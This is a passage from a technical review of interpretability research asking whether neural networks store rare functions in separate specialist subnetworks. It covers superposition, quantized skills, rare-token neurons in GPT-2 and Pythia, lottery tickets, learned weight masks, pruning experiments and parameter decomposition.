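A second number, used only for B, would prevent the clashes, so the benefit of separate storage is also $p^2/3$. When $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the benefit of storing a feature at all falls by a factor of 100, while the benefit of storing it separately falls by a factor of 10,000. In a network with more features than neurons, rare functions should therefore be the last to get their own neurons.

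Rare features should also share mainly with each other. Sharing between two features with probabilities $p$ and $q$ adds $pq/3$ to the loss. For a feature with $q=0.001$, sharing with a feature that is active half the time cancels half the benefit of storing the rare one. Sharing with an equally rare feature cancels a thousandth of it.

Experiments with small trained networks fit this reasoning. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was active on 30 percent of inputs, each neuron served a single feature. At 3 percent, a few neurons each served many of the less important features, and at 0.1 percent every neuron served many.

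A network may not store a feature that is rarer than the others. In another experiment, five features shared two dimensions, and each was active 5 percent of the time. When the researchers made one feature rarer, the other four moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives each feature its own probability of being active, also describes a phase in which some features overlap and others are missing.

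### What the argument assumes

The calculation treats both features as equally important. Importance multiplies the loss from an error, so it can compensate for rarity. But for separate storage to be as useful at $p=0.001$ as at $p=0.1$, errors on the rarer pair would have to matter 10,000 times as much.

It also treats the features as independent. Sharing does as much harm as ignoring one feature if A and B always occur together, because they clash whenever they are active, but it does no harm if they never occur together. So a dense network loses least by sharing between inputs that never mix, which are also the inputs that seem best suited to separate experts.

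A rare behaviour probably involves several features that occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features within a set always occurred together. The network stored each set along ten directions nearly at right angles to one another. Each set therefore takes up the whole layer, and deleting a subspace to remove one set would also damage the other. A search for specialist neurons or specialist subspaces would fail here.

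The argument also assumes that neurons are scarce, since a network with neurons to spare gains nothing by making features share them. It also takes $p$ to be a feature's frequency in training, not in use. If someone deliberately trains a model on many examples of a behaviour that is rare in use, the argument gives no reason to expect that behaviour to share its neurons.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

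Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge and skills come in discrete units called quanta. Each quantum is "an indivisible computational module" that might, for example, retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

Suppose an input needs the $k$-th most common quantum with probability $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still makes avoidable errors on the rest, so its loss exceeds the minimum by

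$$L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

approximately. Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A model with $N$ parameters then learns about $N/C$ quanta, and its loss falls as a power of $N$, which is roughly what happens as language models grow. On this account, a rare skill gets as much room as a common one or none at all.

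They tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. In each input, one of 500 control bits is on to indicate the subtask, and another 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three of the random bits, and the network has to say whether their sum is odd or even. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

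Networks with one hidden layer made no progress on a subtask for a while and then learned it quickly. They learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly because it combined many such drops. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that on a related parity task, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical subtask. The theory isn't exact even on parity. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that under the best-performing training settings, the loss fell at a rate between the predictions of the quantization model and a rival model.

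Language fits the picture less well. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens earlier and rare ones much later. But when Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than just one. If quanta exist, most tokens must depend on several of them. Michaud and colleagues say that treating everything models learn as discrete is "probably our riskiest assumption".

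### Separate learning and shared storage

Learning skills at separate times doesn't imply storing them in separate places. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing. They describe the network's output as a sum of skill functions, each multiplied by two trainable numbers of its own. The strength $R_k$ of skill $k$ then grows with training time $T$ as

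$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta\, p_k S T}}$$

where $S$ is the full strength and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Time appears only in the product $p_kT$, so a skill that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to learn. After Nam and colleagues calibrated the model on a single skill, it predicted when a 1,000-neuron network would begin to learn each of five parity skills.

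But the model has separate storage built in, because it gives each skill its own two numbers. Predicting the timing correctly is therefore not evidence that the real network stores the skills separately. That network also had 200 neurons per skill, so there was little pressure for skills to share neurons.

When other experiments in the same paper varied the number of neurons, the results fit a model in which each skill needs about four neurons, and the more frequent skills usually got neurons first. This is closer to evidence of separate storage, but it doesn't show which neurons each skill uses. At four neurons per skill, a 500-neuron network has room for only 125 of Michaud and colleagues' 500 subtasks, so if it learned many more, some would have to share neurons. Pruning a trained parity network is a more direct test of separate storage.

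*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a network can learn features in sudden steps and still store them in shared dimensions. In one training run, individual features jumped from one arrangement to another, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did, but every feature ended up sharing a dimension with another.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in a small language model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and computed how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on each token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. But the method groups tokens without showing whether each group relies on its own weights. Two gradients can be orthogonal and still involve all the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The sample was also so small that it would miss most rare skills.

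### Neurons that affect rare words

Three papers from 2025 looked for specialist neurons directly, in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. The first, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, May 2025), held one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss on rare tokens rose or fell. The tokens came from a 25,088-token sample of web text. A token counted as rare if it was a correctly spelled English word in the less frequent half of tokens.

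The neurons of Pythia-410M fell into three groups when ranked by this influence. The top 1.7 percent formed a plateau, with more influence than the trend among lower-ranked neurons would predict. About 11 percent followed a power law, in which influence falls by a constant factor each time the rank doubles. The remaining 87 percent had very little influence. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, September 2025) repeated the ranking for common tokens and found a power law without a plateau, with influence falling by a factor of about 3.6 each time the rank doubled.

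A few neurons have an unusually large effect on rare words, but this doesn't show that they are rarely used. A neuron could affect rare words by making *all* of them more or less likely on every token. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found neurons that adjust the scores of tokens in proportion to their frequency. The papers also don't report how much the loss on common tokens rises when the plateau neurons are removed together, so they don't establish a double dissociation.

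Influence in a late layer can also be misleading. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, *Darkness Visible* (2026) re-examined "knowledge neurons", which an earlier method had identified as storing facts. For each of 20 prompts about different facts, it listed the 20 neurons with the highest scores. On average, 7.3 of them belonged to the same group of 27 neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct the output without storing the facts. The same may be true of the plateau neurons.

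### A coordinated group without clusters

The May paper reports that the rare-token neurons form a "coordinated subnetwork". The two September papers, one by Liu and the other *Distributed Specialization* by Liu, Wang and Li (2025), report no clustering and no special routing. The papers measured different things, so their conclusions do not necessarily contradict each other.

The May paper tests whether the neurons tend to be active together. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. Yet the correlations in its appendix are tiny, between 0.004 and 0.052 for the rare-token groups and between −0.007 and 0.017 for random ones, possibly because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, depends on the neurons' average activity. If one neuron's activations on four tokens are 2, 0, 2 and 0, and another's are 2, 2, 0 and 0, the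 cosine similarity is 0.5 but the correlation is zero.

Another measure of coordination is the number of directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in a group's activity, divided by the number of neurons. In *Distributed Specialization*, this ratio was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random neurons. It would be 0.02 if the neurons in a group of 50 always rose and fell together, so the coordination among rare-token neurons appears real but weak.

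The September papers then tested whether the rare-token neurons divide into communities. They linked the neurons by how closely their activations were related and calculated modularity, which is the share of link strength that falls inside communities minus the share expected by chance. One paper used correlation, and the other used mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships.

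| Model | Links | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Correlation | 0.05 (boosting), 0.03 (suppressing) | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | Correlation | 0.11 (boosting), 0.07 (suppressing) | 0.09 |
| Pythia-1B | Mutual information | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Mutual information | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Mutual information | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | Mutual information | 0.31 | 0.19 |
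| GPT-2 XL | Mutual information | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Correlations show no sign of clustering. With mutual information, the rare-token neurons score higher in all five models, although the difference is statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. These scores are better read as weak evidence for clustering, because if there were no real difference, all five would be higher only about once in 32 times (assuming the models are independent, which models from the same family may not be). The paper instead calls the pattern inconsistent and concludes that the neurons are distributed.

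A more basic problem is that the test's graphs contain only the rare-token neurons, so modularity measures whether that group splits into smaller ones, not whether it stands apart from the rest of the layer. Four neurons that form two unrelated pairs have a modularity of 0.5, while four that are all equally linked have a modularity of zero. A single, tightly connected module for rare words would therefore score low, so the low scores don't rule out such a module or contradict the May paper.

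To test for routing, Liu switched off attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In Pythia-410M, switching off the head with the most effect reduced the plateau neurons' activation by 7.8 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for a randomly chosen head and 42 percent for all the heads in a layer. Attention patterns on rare and common tokens were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. *Distributed Specialization* reports similar results for other models, but its figures for the attention patterns are identical to Liu's, so those figures may not be independent confirmation.

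These experiments make a dedicated attention head for rare words unlikely. But a mixture of experts doesn't need one, because its router takes the token's own vector as input. The plateau neurons' incoming weights could likewise make them highly selective without attention.

### Rare words and rare behaviours

Even a clear result about rare words would be weak evidence about rare behaviour. A model can do something unusual and dangerous in ordinary words, such as approving a payment it should have refused. Conversely, a rare word often appears in an ordinary sentence, where the model can use its common machinery for grammar and copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that attention heads that copy earlier text work less well on rare tokens, although copying is the same task for any token.

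The words in these studies also aren't very rare. The May paper's cut-off was the 50th percentile of frequency. *Distributed Specialization* used the 15th, but first excluded the rarest tokens because their results were unstable. Those tokens are the closest match to the inputs that concern an auditor. All three papers examined only the last MLP layer, whereas a complex behaviour probably depends on many.

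### Rare facts and languages

Some 2026 work on other rare material supports the frequency argument. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied SAE features that respond to a single token in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Of these features, 66.5 percent responded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, which make up about 18 percent of the model's vocabulary. Only 27.8 percent responded to rarer tokens, ranked below 10,000, which make up about 80 percent of the vocabulary. The paper suggests that rare tokens "must share capacity". The gap may also come partly from the SAE, since SAEs tend to miss infrequent features.

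Research on factual knowledge offers some evidence that rare inputs do get machinery of their own. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for MLP neurons that activate consistently across different prompts about the same person, place or other entity. They found candidates in every model, mostly in early layers. The same neurons responded to aliases, misspellings and names in other languages, so they seem to track the entity rather than the spelling. Most entities appear in very little text, which would make such a neuron a rarely used specialist. But these are single neurons rather than subnetworks, and a neuron that always responds to one entity may have other uses.

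Whether a language gets its own neurons seems to depend more on its relatedness to other languages than on its rarity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) counted the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B tied to one language and those tied to several. Vietnamese had 199 neurons of its own and English had 188, although Vietnamese is surely much rarer in the training data. Chinese had only 27 of its own and shared 376, most often with Japanese. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) found that few neurons in a middle layer responded to only one topic, language or abstract pattern, and that most contributed to many.

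Neurons can also be selective for inputs that a model has hardly learned to process. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) found many Japanese-specific neurons in ParsBERT, a model of Persian, but few or none for English, French, German or Turkish. ParsBERT presumably trained on very little Japanese, so these neurons may only be responding to an unfamiliar script. Removing them would show whether they do anything useful, but only if the model can process some Japanese in the first place.

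## Lottery tickets and learned weight masks

Most clustering and lesion studies treat whole neurons as units, which may be too coarse for finding specialists. Two functions can share a neuron but use different weights into and out of it. A weight mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed, can pick out a subnetwork at this finer scale. Researchers have used masks to ask which part of a network can be trained on its own, and which part of a trained network carries out a particular function.

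### Train, prune, rewind, repeat

Pruning can delete over 90 percent of a trained network's weights without lowering its accuracy. But if researchers gave the pruned network new random weights and trained it again, it usually did worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it trains well if each remaining weight starts from the value it had at the start of the original training. Their procedure has five steps:

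1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, such as 20 percent, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired.

Seven rounds of pruning 20 percent of the remaining weights leave about 21 percent of the original weights. Frankle and Carbin call the resulting subnetwork a winning ticket if, when trained on its own, it matches the original network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They hypothesise that every randomly initialised dense network contains one.

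They tested it on small image classifiers. The table shows the ticket size at which test accuracy peaked.

| Network and data | Weights in full network | Share kept at peak accuracy | Gain over full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 266,000 | 13.5% | over 0.3 points |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points |
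| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points |

The fully connected network still performed as well as the original with 3.6 percent of its weights, or about 9,600. When Frankle and Carbin used a mask that kept 21 percent of the weights but drew new random starting values, the network took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss as it did with the original starting values, and it was half a percentage point less accurate. They conjectured that ordinary training of a dense network also finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, but they described this as untested.

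### One mask for every input

A ticket computes $f(x;\,m\odot\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The mask does not depend on the input $x$, so a winning ticket's sparsity is fixed, and the same 9,600 weights process a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8. Searching for specialists requires a separate mask for each function.

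Step 4 also discards everything the weights have learned, so the ticket shows which starting values were useful for training but not what any part of the finished network does.

### A mask for one function

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* introduced a way to search a finished network for the weights behind a chosen function. The network's weights stay frozen. Each weight $i$ gets a trainable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it:

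$$P(b_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it is removed. Every $l_i$ starts at about 2.2, which gives each weight a 0.9 probability of staying. At each step, the program draws a random mask, runs the masked network on examples of only one function, and adjusts the $l_i$ to reduce the errors. A penalty proportional to the sum of the $l_i$ pushes them down, so a weight tends to stay only if it is needed for that function. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability of staying is above one half.

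Training by gradients needs a slope, and a quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 has none. The program therefore draws $b_i$ in two stages. It first computes a number between 0 and 1,

$$s_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)$$

where the sigmoid is the function in the previous formula and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. It then rounds $s_i$ to get $b_i$. The network runs with the rounded value, while the update to $l_i$ uses the slope of $s_i$.

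If the penalty is too weak, masks for different functions will seem to share weights that neither function needs, and if it is too strong, the masks will lose weights that the functions do need. The researchers set its strength by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until performance began to drop, and then lowering it slightly.

### Two operations and two sums

The researchers applied the method to two arithmetic tasks. In the first, a network receives a pair of two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and returns the last two digits of the result. In the second, it receives four numbers through separate inputs and returns the sums $a+b$ and $c+d$ through separate outputs. They trained ordinary feedforward networks and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, to near-perfect accuracy before learning a mask for each function.

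Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy on function A, then on function B. A is addition or the first sum, and B is multiplication or the second sum. Guessing gives about 1 percent accuracy.

| Weights in use | Add or multiply, feedforward | Add or multiply, LSTM | Two sums, feedforward | Two sums, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mask for A | 100 / 0 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
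| All except the mask for A | 13 / 69 | 2 / 6 | 20 / 94 | 2 / 100 |
| Only the mask for B | 1 / 100 | 2 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 100 |
| All except the mask for B | 20 / 17 | 1 / 2 | 92 / 21 | 99 / 2 |

The rows in which a mask's weights are removed test specialization better than the rows in which the mask runs alone. All four networks look perfectly specialized when a mask runs alone, but the search makes this likely because it deletes any weight that only the other function needs. When a mask's weights are removed, the two sums show a clear double dissociation, but addition and multiplication do not. In the LSTM, removing either mask ruins both operations. In the feedforward network, removing the multiplication mask harms addition about as much as multiplication. This may be partly because multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

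The networks separated two copies of the same operation more cleanly than two different operations. Weight sharing seems to depend more on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they do similar work. The paper concludes that networks tend to keep different functions apart to some degree but do not reuse them, so they learn addition twice if two pairs of numbers arrive in different places. It suggests that reuse is hard because the weights that carry numbers to a shared adder also transform them, and the adder would need both pairs in the same format.

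A method that rarely finds sharing might be unable to detect it. To check this, the researchers edited a network so that its hidden layers received both pairs of numbers in the same form. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

A mask identifies a set of weights that is enough for a function, but other sets may be enough too. When the researchers removed the weights identified for one sum from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers intact, accuracy on both sums was still around 90 percent. They take this as a sign that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the job. Removing one specialist may therefore leave another that can perform the same function.

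The network's spare capacity also matters. In another experiment, researchers trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and froze the weights each task used before starting the next. New tasks mostly used free weights and reused frozen ones only when a layer had filled up. This fits the argument that scarce capacity causes tasks to share weights, although ordinary training does not freeze old weights this way.

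### Weights for one class or one command

In the same paper, the researchers looked for weights that serve a single image class. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, they trained a mask on the other nine and compared it with a mask trained on all ten. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. The drop was roughly 30 to 40 percent larger in networks trained with dropout than in those trained without it.

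This looks like much stronger specialisation than Hod and colleagues found, whose clusters nearly always failed a test for class-specific damage. One difference is that the mask search targets a class, whereas clustering doesn't. But the search may also produce some of the damage. Because "airplane" is never the right answer in the nine-class data, deleting a weight that makes the network more likely to answer "airplane" lowers the loss, even if that weight also serves other classes. The researchers kept the final layer's mask fixed, which stops the search from disconnecting the airplane output, but the search can still suppress evidence for airplanes in earlier layers.

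Some weights serve even narrower sets of inputs. SCAN is an artificial language task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". The researchers trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a selection that included "jump" by itself but left out longer commands containing it. The masked networks did much worse on those longer commands, even though the selection showed the same rules applied to other verbs. The networks had evidently used some weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule for "twice". These weights are close to the specialists that the mixture claim describes, except that commands with "jump" were common in the networks' training data.

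### Can a mask create the function it finds?

The most serious objection to all these results is that searching for a mask is a form of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that let networks with random weights classify images with 86 percent accuracy on MNIST and 41 percent on CIFAR-10, although those networks had learned nothing before the search began.

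Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took this much further. In a large image network with random weights, Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched a *trained* ResNet-34 on ImageNet while having fewer weights. Their method gives each weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. If $w_{uv}$ is the weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, its score $s_{uv}$ changes by

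$$s_{uv}\;\leftarrow\;s_{uv}-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $I_v$ is the total input to neuron $v$, $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$ and $\eta$ sets the step size. The score rises if the weight's contribution would move neuron $v$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Even a weight that is currently switched off gets an update, so it can return. The weights themselves never change.

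Ramanujan and colleagues explain why such subnetworks should exist with a simple probability argument. Let $q$ be the tiny chance that a given subnetwork happens to work well, and $S$ the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them works is roughly $(1-q)^S$. If $q$ is one in a billion and the network has just 40 removable weights, $S$ is $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. (Subnetworks overlap, so they are not really independent, and the argument is an intuition rather than a proof.)

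A much smaller example shows how this could mislead a search for specialists. Suppose four links carry a number $x$ to an output, multiplying it by 0.7, −0.4, 1.3 and −0.9, and the output adds the results to give $0.7x$. A mask that keeps only the first and third links gives $2x$. A researcher who searched for a "doubling module" would find one that works perfectly, even though the full network always multiplies by 0.7.

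### Controls in trained networks

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* addresses the objection by masking only about half of a network, either the layers near the input or those near the output. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones, which are still fitted to the original signals. In almost all the networks tested, accuracy fell only a little. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sums task with its early layers masked. A smaller version did not have this problem, and the researchers suspect that the large one combined several parallel routes and that masking half the layers cut those routes partway through.

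They also repeated the search on pairs of image classes and found that two masks for the same pair overlapped by 93 percent, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. This rules out each search returning an arbitrary selection. But the searches started from the same frozen network with the same initial probabilities, so they could also have produced similar masks if they had created the function.

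Ablation is a more direct answer to the objection. In the example with four links, removing the "doubling module" can't take away an ability to double, because the network has none. But if removing a mask's weights from a trained network destroys one function and spares another, the network was using those weights for the function it lost.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used ablation and a search of untrained networks to study whether a network that solves a task made up of two subroutines has a separate subnetwork for each. In one task, the network sees four images, each with two shapes, and must pick the odd one out. In the other three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, so the subroutines are detecting "inside" and detecting "touching". To test a subnetwork for "inside", they compared its accuracy on puzzles where the odd image breaks only the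 "inside" rule with its accuracy on puzzles where the odd image breaks only the "touching" rule. Then they removed the subnetwork and ran both tests on the rest of the network.

They did the same for the number of shapes in an image, and for grammatical agreement between words in BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. Across two types of image network and BERT-Small, they tested 16 combinations of model, task and subroutine. The subnetwork's accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of puzzle in all 16, but after the subnetwork was removed, the remaining network's accuracy did so in only 8. A double dissociation requires the difference after removal to hold for both subroutines, and it did in only two of the eight pairings of model and task. As with the arithmetic networks, testing a subnetwork on its own suggests more specialisation than removing it does.

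In the untrained networks, the search also found subnetworks that performed one subroutine and failed the other, so that result alone is not evidence of learned structure. The ablation results, however, differed from those in the trained networks. Removing such a subnetwork left the random ResNet-50 at chance on both kinds of puzzle, while random BERT-Small models often did better on the subroutine whose weights had been removed. All four results for BERT-Small and three of the six for ResNet-50 stood out from these controls, but neither result for the inside-and-touching task did.

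The comparison with random networks somewhat favors the trained ones. For each subroutine, Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings, including the layer at which masking starts, that gave the most selective ablation in the trained model on separate validation data. They then used the same settings on random networks without retuning them. This could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain the largest differences.

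They also compared masks from repeated searches of one ResNet-50. Three masks for "inside" overlapped by 96 to 99 percent, depending on the layer, but three for "number" overlapped by only 13 to 52 percent. Calling any one of the latter "the number subnetwork" is therefore misleading, because many different sets of weights are enough. These subnetworks are also not small, since each "inside" mask kept about 27 percent of the weights in the layers searched.

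Pretraining on general text made the ablation results in BERT-Small more consistent, but comparable pretraining made no clear difference in the image networks. Lepori and colleagues also pruned ResNet-50 models in the fixed way before searching for subroutines, and the results closely resembled those for the full networks. A network's size, whether that of a winning ticket or ten times larger, is therefore weak evidence of whether it divides into specialists.

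A mask search, like the lesion studies of language models, works only for functions that the researcher has already named. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Skills spread over shared neurons

If skills have separate parts, it should be possible to keep one skill and cut away the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this on an extended version of the parity task that Michaud had earlier used to test the quantization model. This version has six subtasks, and several control bits can be on at once. When three are on, the network must compute whether the sum of the nine bits in those subtasks is odd or even. The networks learned subtasks 0, 1 and 2 both separately and combined, and likewise subtasks 3, 4 and 5.

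Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep the first combination and remove the second. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first combination, and pruned neurons starting with those that had the smallest effect. Accuracy fell quickly, but 1,000 more training steps could often restore it. That is too few steps to learn such a combination from scratch, so a quick recovery means that part of the mechanism for computing it had survived.

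By the same test, the second combination often survived as well. Even when the researchers pruned as many neurons as the first could tolerate, a little training often restored part of the second. The two skills shared neurons, and how much they shared depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In some networks, the skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one permanently. Networks with the same design and data can therefore differ in whether they meet the condition of separable function, so a finding about one may not hold for another.

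The result is evidence against the idea that each skill is a module with its own neurons. However, the test removes whole neurons, so it could miss skills that share neurons but use different weights. It also doesn't compare common skills with rare ones.

A special penalty during further training, called group lasso, made the skills much easier to separate. It adds the following quantity, multiplied by a constant, to the loss:

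$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. Suppose a skill needs two weights of size 3 and 4. The penalty is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ if both belong to one neuron and $3+4=7$ if they belong to different neurons, so it favours using fewer neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained the network with this penalty for 10,000 steps on the first combination only. They could then prune the network further, but they could not recover the second combination at any level of pruning. This shows that training can push one skill into fewer neurons and erase another, but it isn't evidence that the skills were separate beforehand.

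Michaud and colleagues also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, to a specialist in Python code. Pruning the MLP neurons that seemed least important for Python raised the loss quickly, though further training on Python reversed much of the increase. After a moderate amount of this training, removing random components worked as well as removing those that seemed least important. They conclude that the model's neurons don't seem to divide into "Python" and "non-Python" ones, at least not in a way the importance scores can identify.

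Pochinkov and colleagues found neurons in Mistral 7B whose removal harmed the model's performance on code but not on biology. This is compatible with Michaud and colleagues' results. A few neurons may be so important to code that losing them is harmful, while most of what the model needs for code is spread over neurons with other uses. Recovery training could also hide an initial advantage of careful pruning. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so their experiment doesn't show which other abilities the models lost.

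Sharing can be almost total when tasks are closely related. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, learned masks for a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or another target, depending on an input signal. Only about 1.5 percent of the weights distinguished between the tasks, and some 85 percent of those were attached to the signal's inputs, so most of the specialised part served to select the target. However, the network performed about equally on all the tasks and had not learned them very well, so a better network might have specialised more.

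### Specialists found by random changes

A different search changes all of a model's weights slightly instead of removing some. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to every weight of pretrained language models and tested each altered copy. They define the density of solutions as

$$\delta(m)=P\bigl(s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the score on a task, $\epsilon$ is the random change and $m$ is the required improvement. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this density increased with size. Near a small model, copies that improve on it are extremely rare, but near a large one they are common enough to find by guessing.

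The improved copies also tended to be specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. A value near 0 means the same copies do well on every task, and a value near 1 means success on one task does not predict success on another. The value rose with model size. They then selected the 50 best copies for a task and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, though they caution that part of the gain comes from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

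Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They froze the model and gave each copy a fixed set of random numbers to add to its scores for the possible next tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3 percent. With the same number of copies, selection and voting raised this to 74.7 percent using altered weights and 81.3 percent using altered token scores. Altered weights reached 80.7 percent with five times as many copies to choose from. Sampling answers from the original model and voting gave 77.7 percent. The researchers attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. They don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but the gains are no longer evidence for it.

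Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer another explanation in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, in which the base model already has the abilities and only needs to be put into a state that uses them. They trained one vector per layer and added it to that layer's activations on every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, almost exactly what LoRA achieved with roughly a hundred times as many trained parameters. On this view, a random change to the weights improves performance on a task when it happens to put the model into a suitable state. This explanation doesn't rule out others, because LoRA kept 61 percent of its gain when Gröger and colleagues removed the part of its effect common to all inputs.

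Even if the network already had the abilities, eliciting them by adding a vector doesn't show that they occupy separate weights. The vector is the same for every input, and the whole frozen network still processes the result.

Each altered copy, with weights $\theta+\epsilon$, is a different dense network rather than a part of the original model. It uses all its weights on every input, and the original model never runs it. A subnetwork selected by a mask is a piece of the model, because its weights are taken from $\theta$. Suppose a model has a single weight and multiplies its input by 1. Multiplying by 1.1 would suit one task better, and multiplying by 0.9 another. Both specialists are very close to the model, even though a model with one weight has no parts that could specialise.

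## Splitting the weights into rarely used components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parameter components, so a weight of 5 might be 3 from one component and 2 from another. This lets it describe two functions that each depend on part of the same weight's value, which a weight mask can't do because it keeps or removes each weight as a whole. The aim is to find a sum in which only a few components matter on any one input. This is the closest thing to a literal test of the mixture claim, because the components are parts of the trained weights and different ones can matter on different inputs.

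### Four aims

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four aims for the components:

- They add up to the network's original weights.
- As few as possible matter on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The first aim excludes newly trained experts like those in Boix-Adsera's imitations, which don't have to add up to the original network's weights. The second is the condition of sparse use. The third covers part of the condition of separable function, because removing a component should leave the network's output unchanged on every input where that component doesn't matter.

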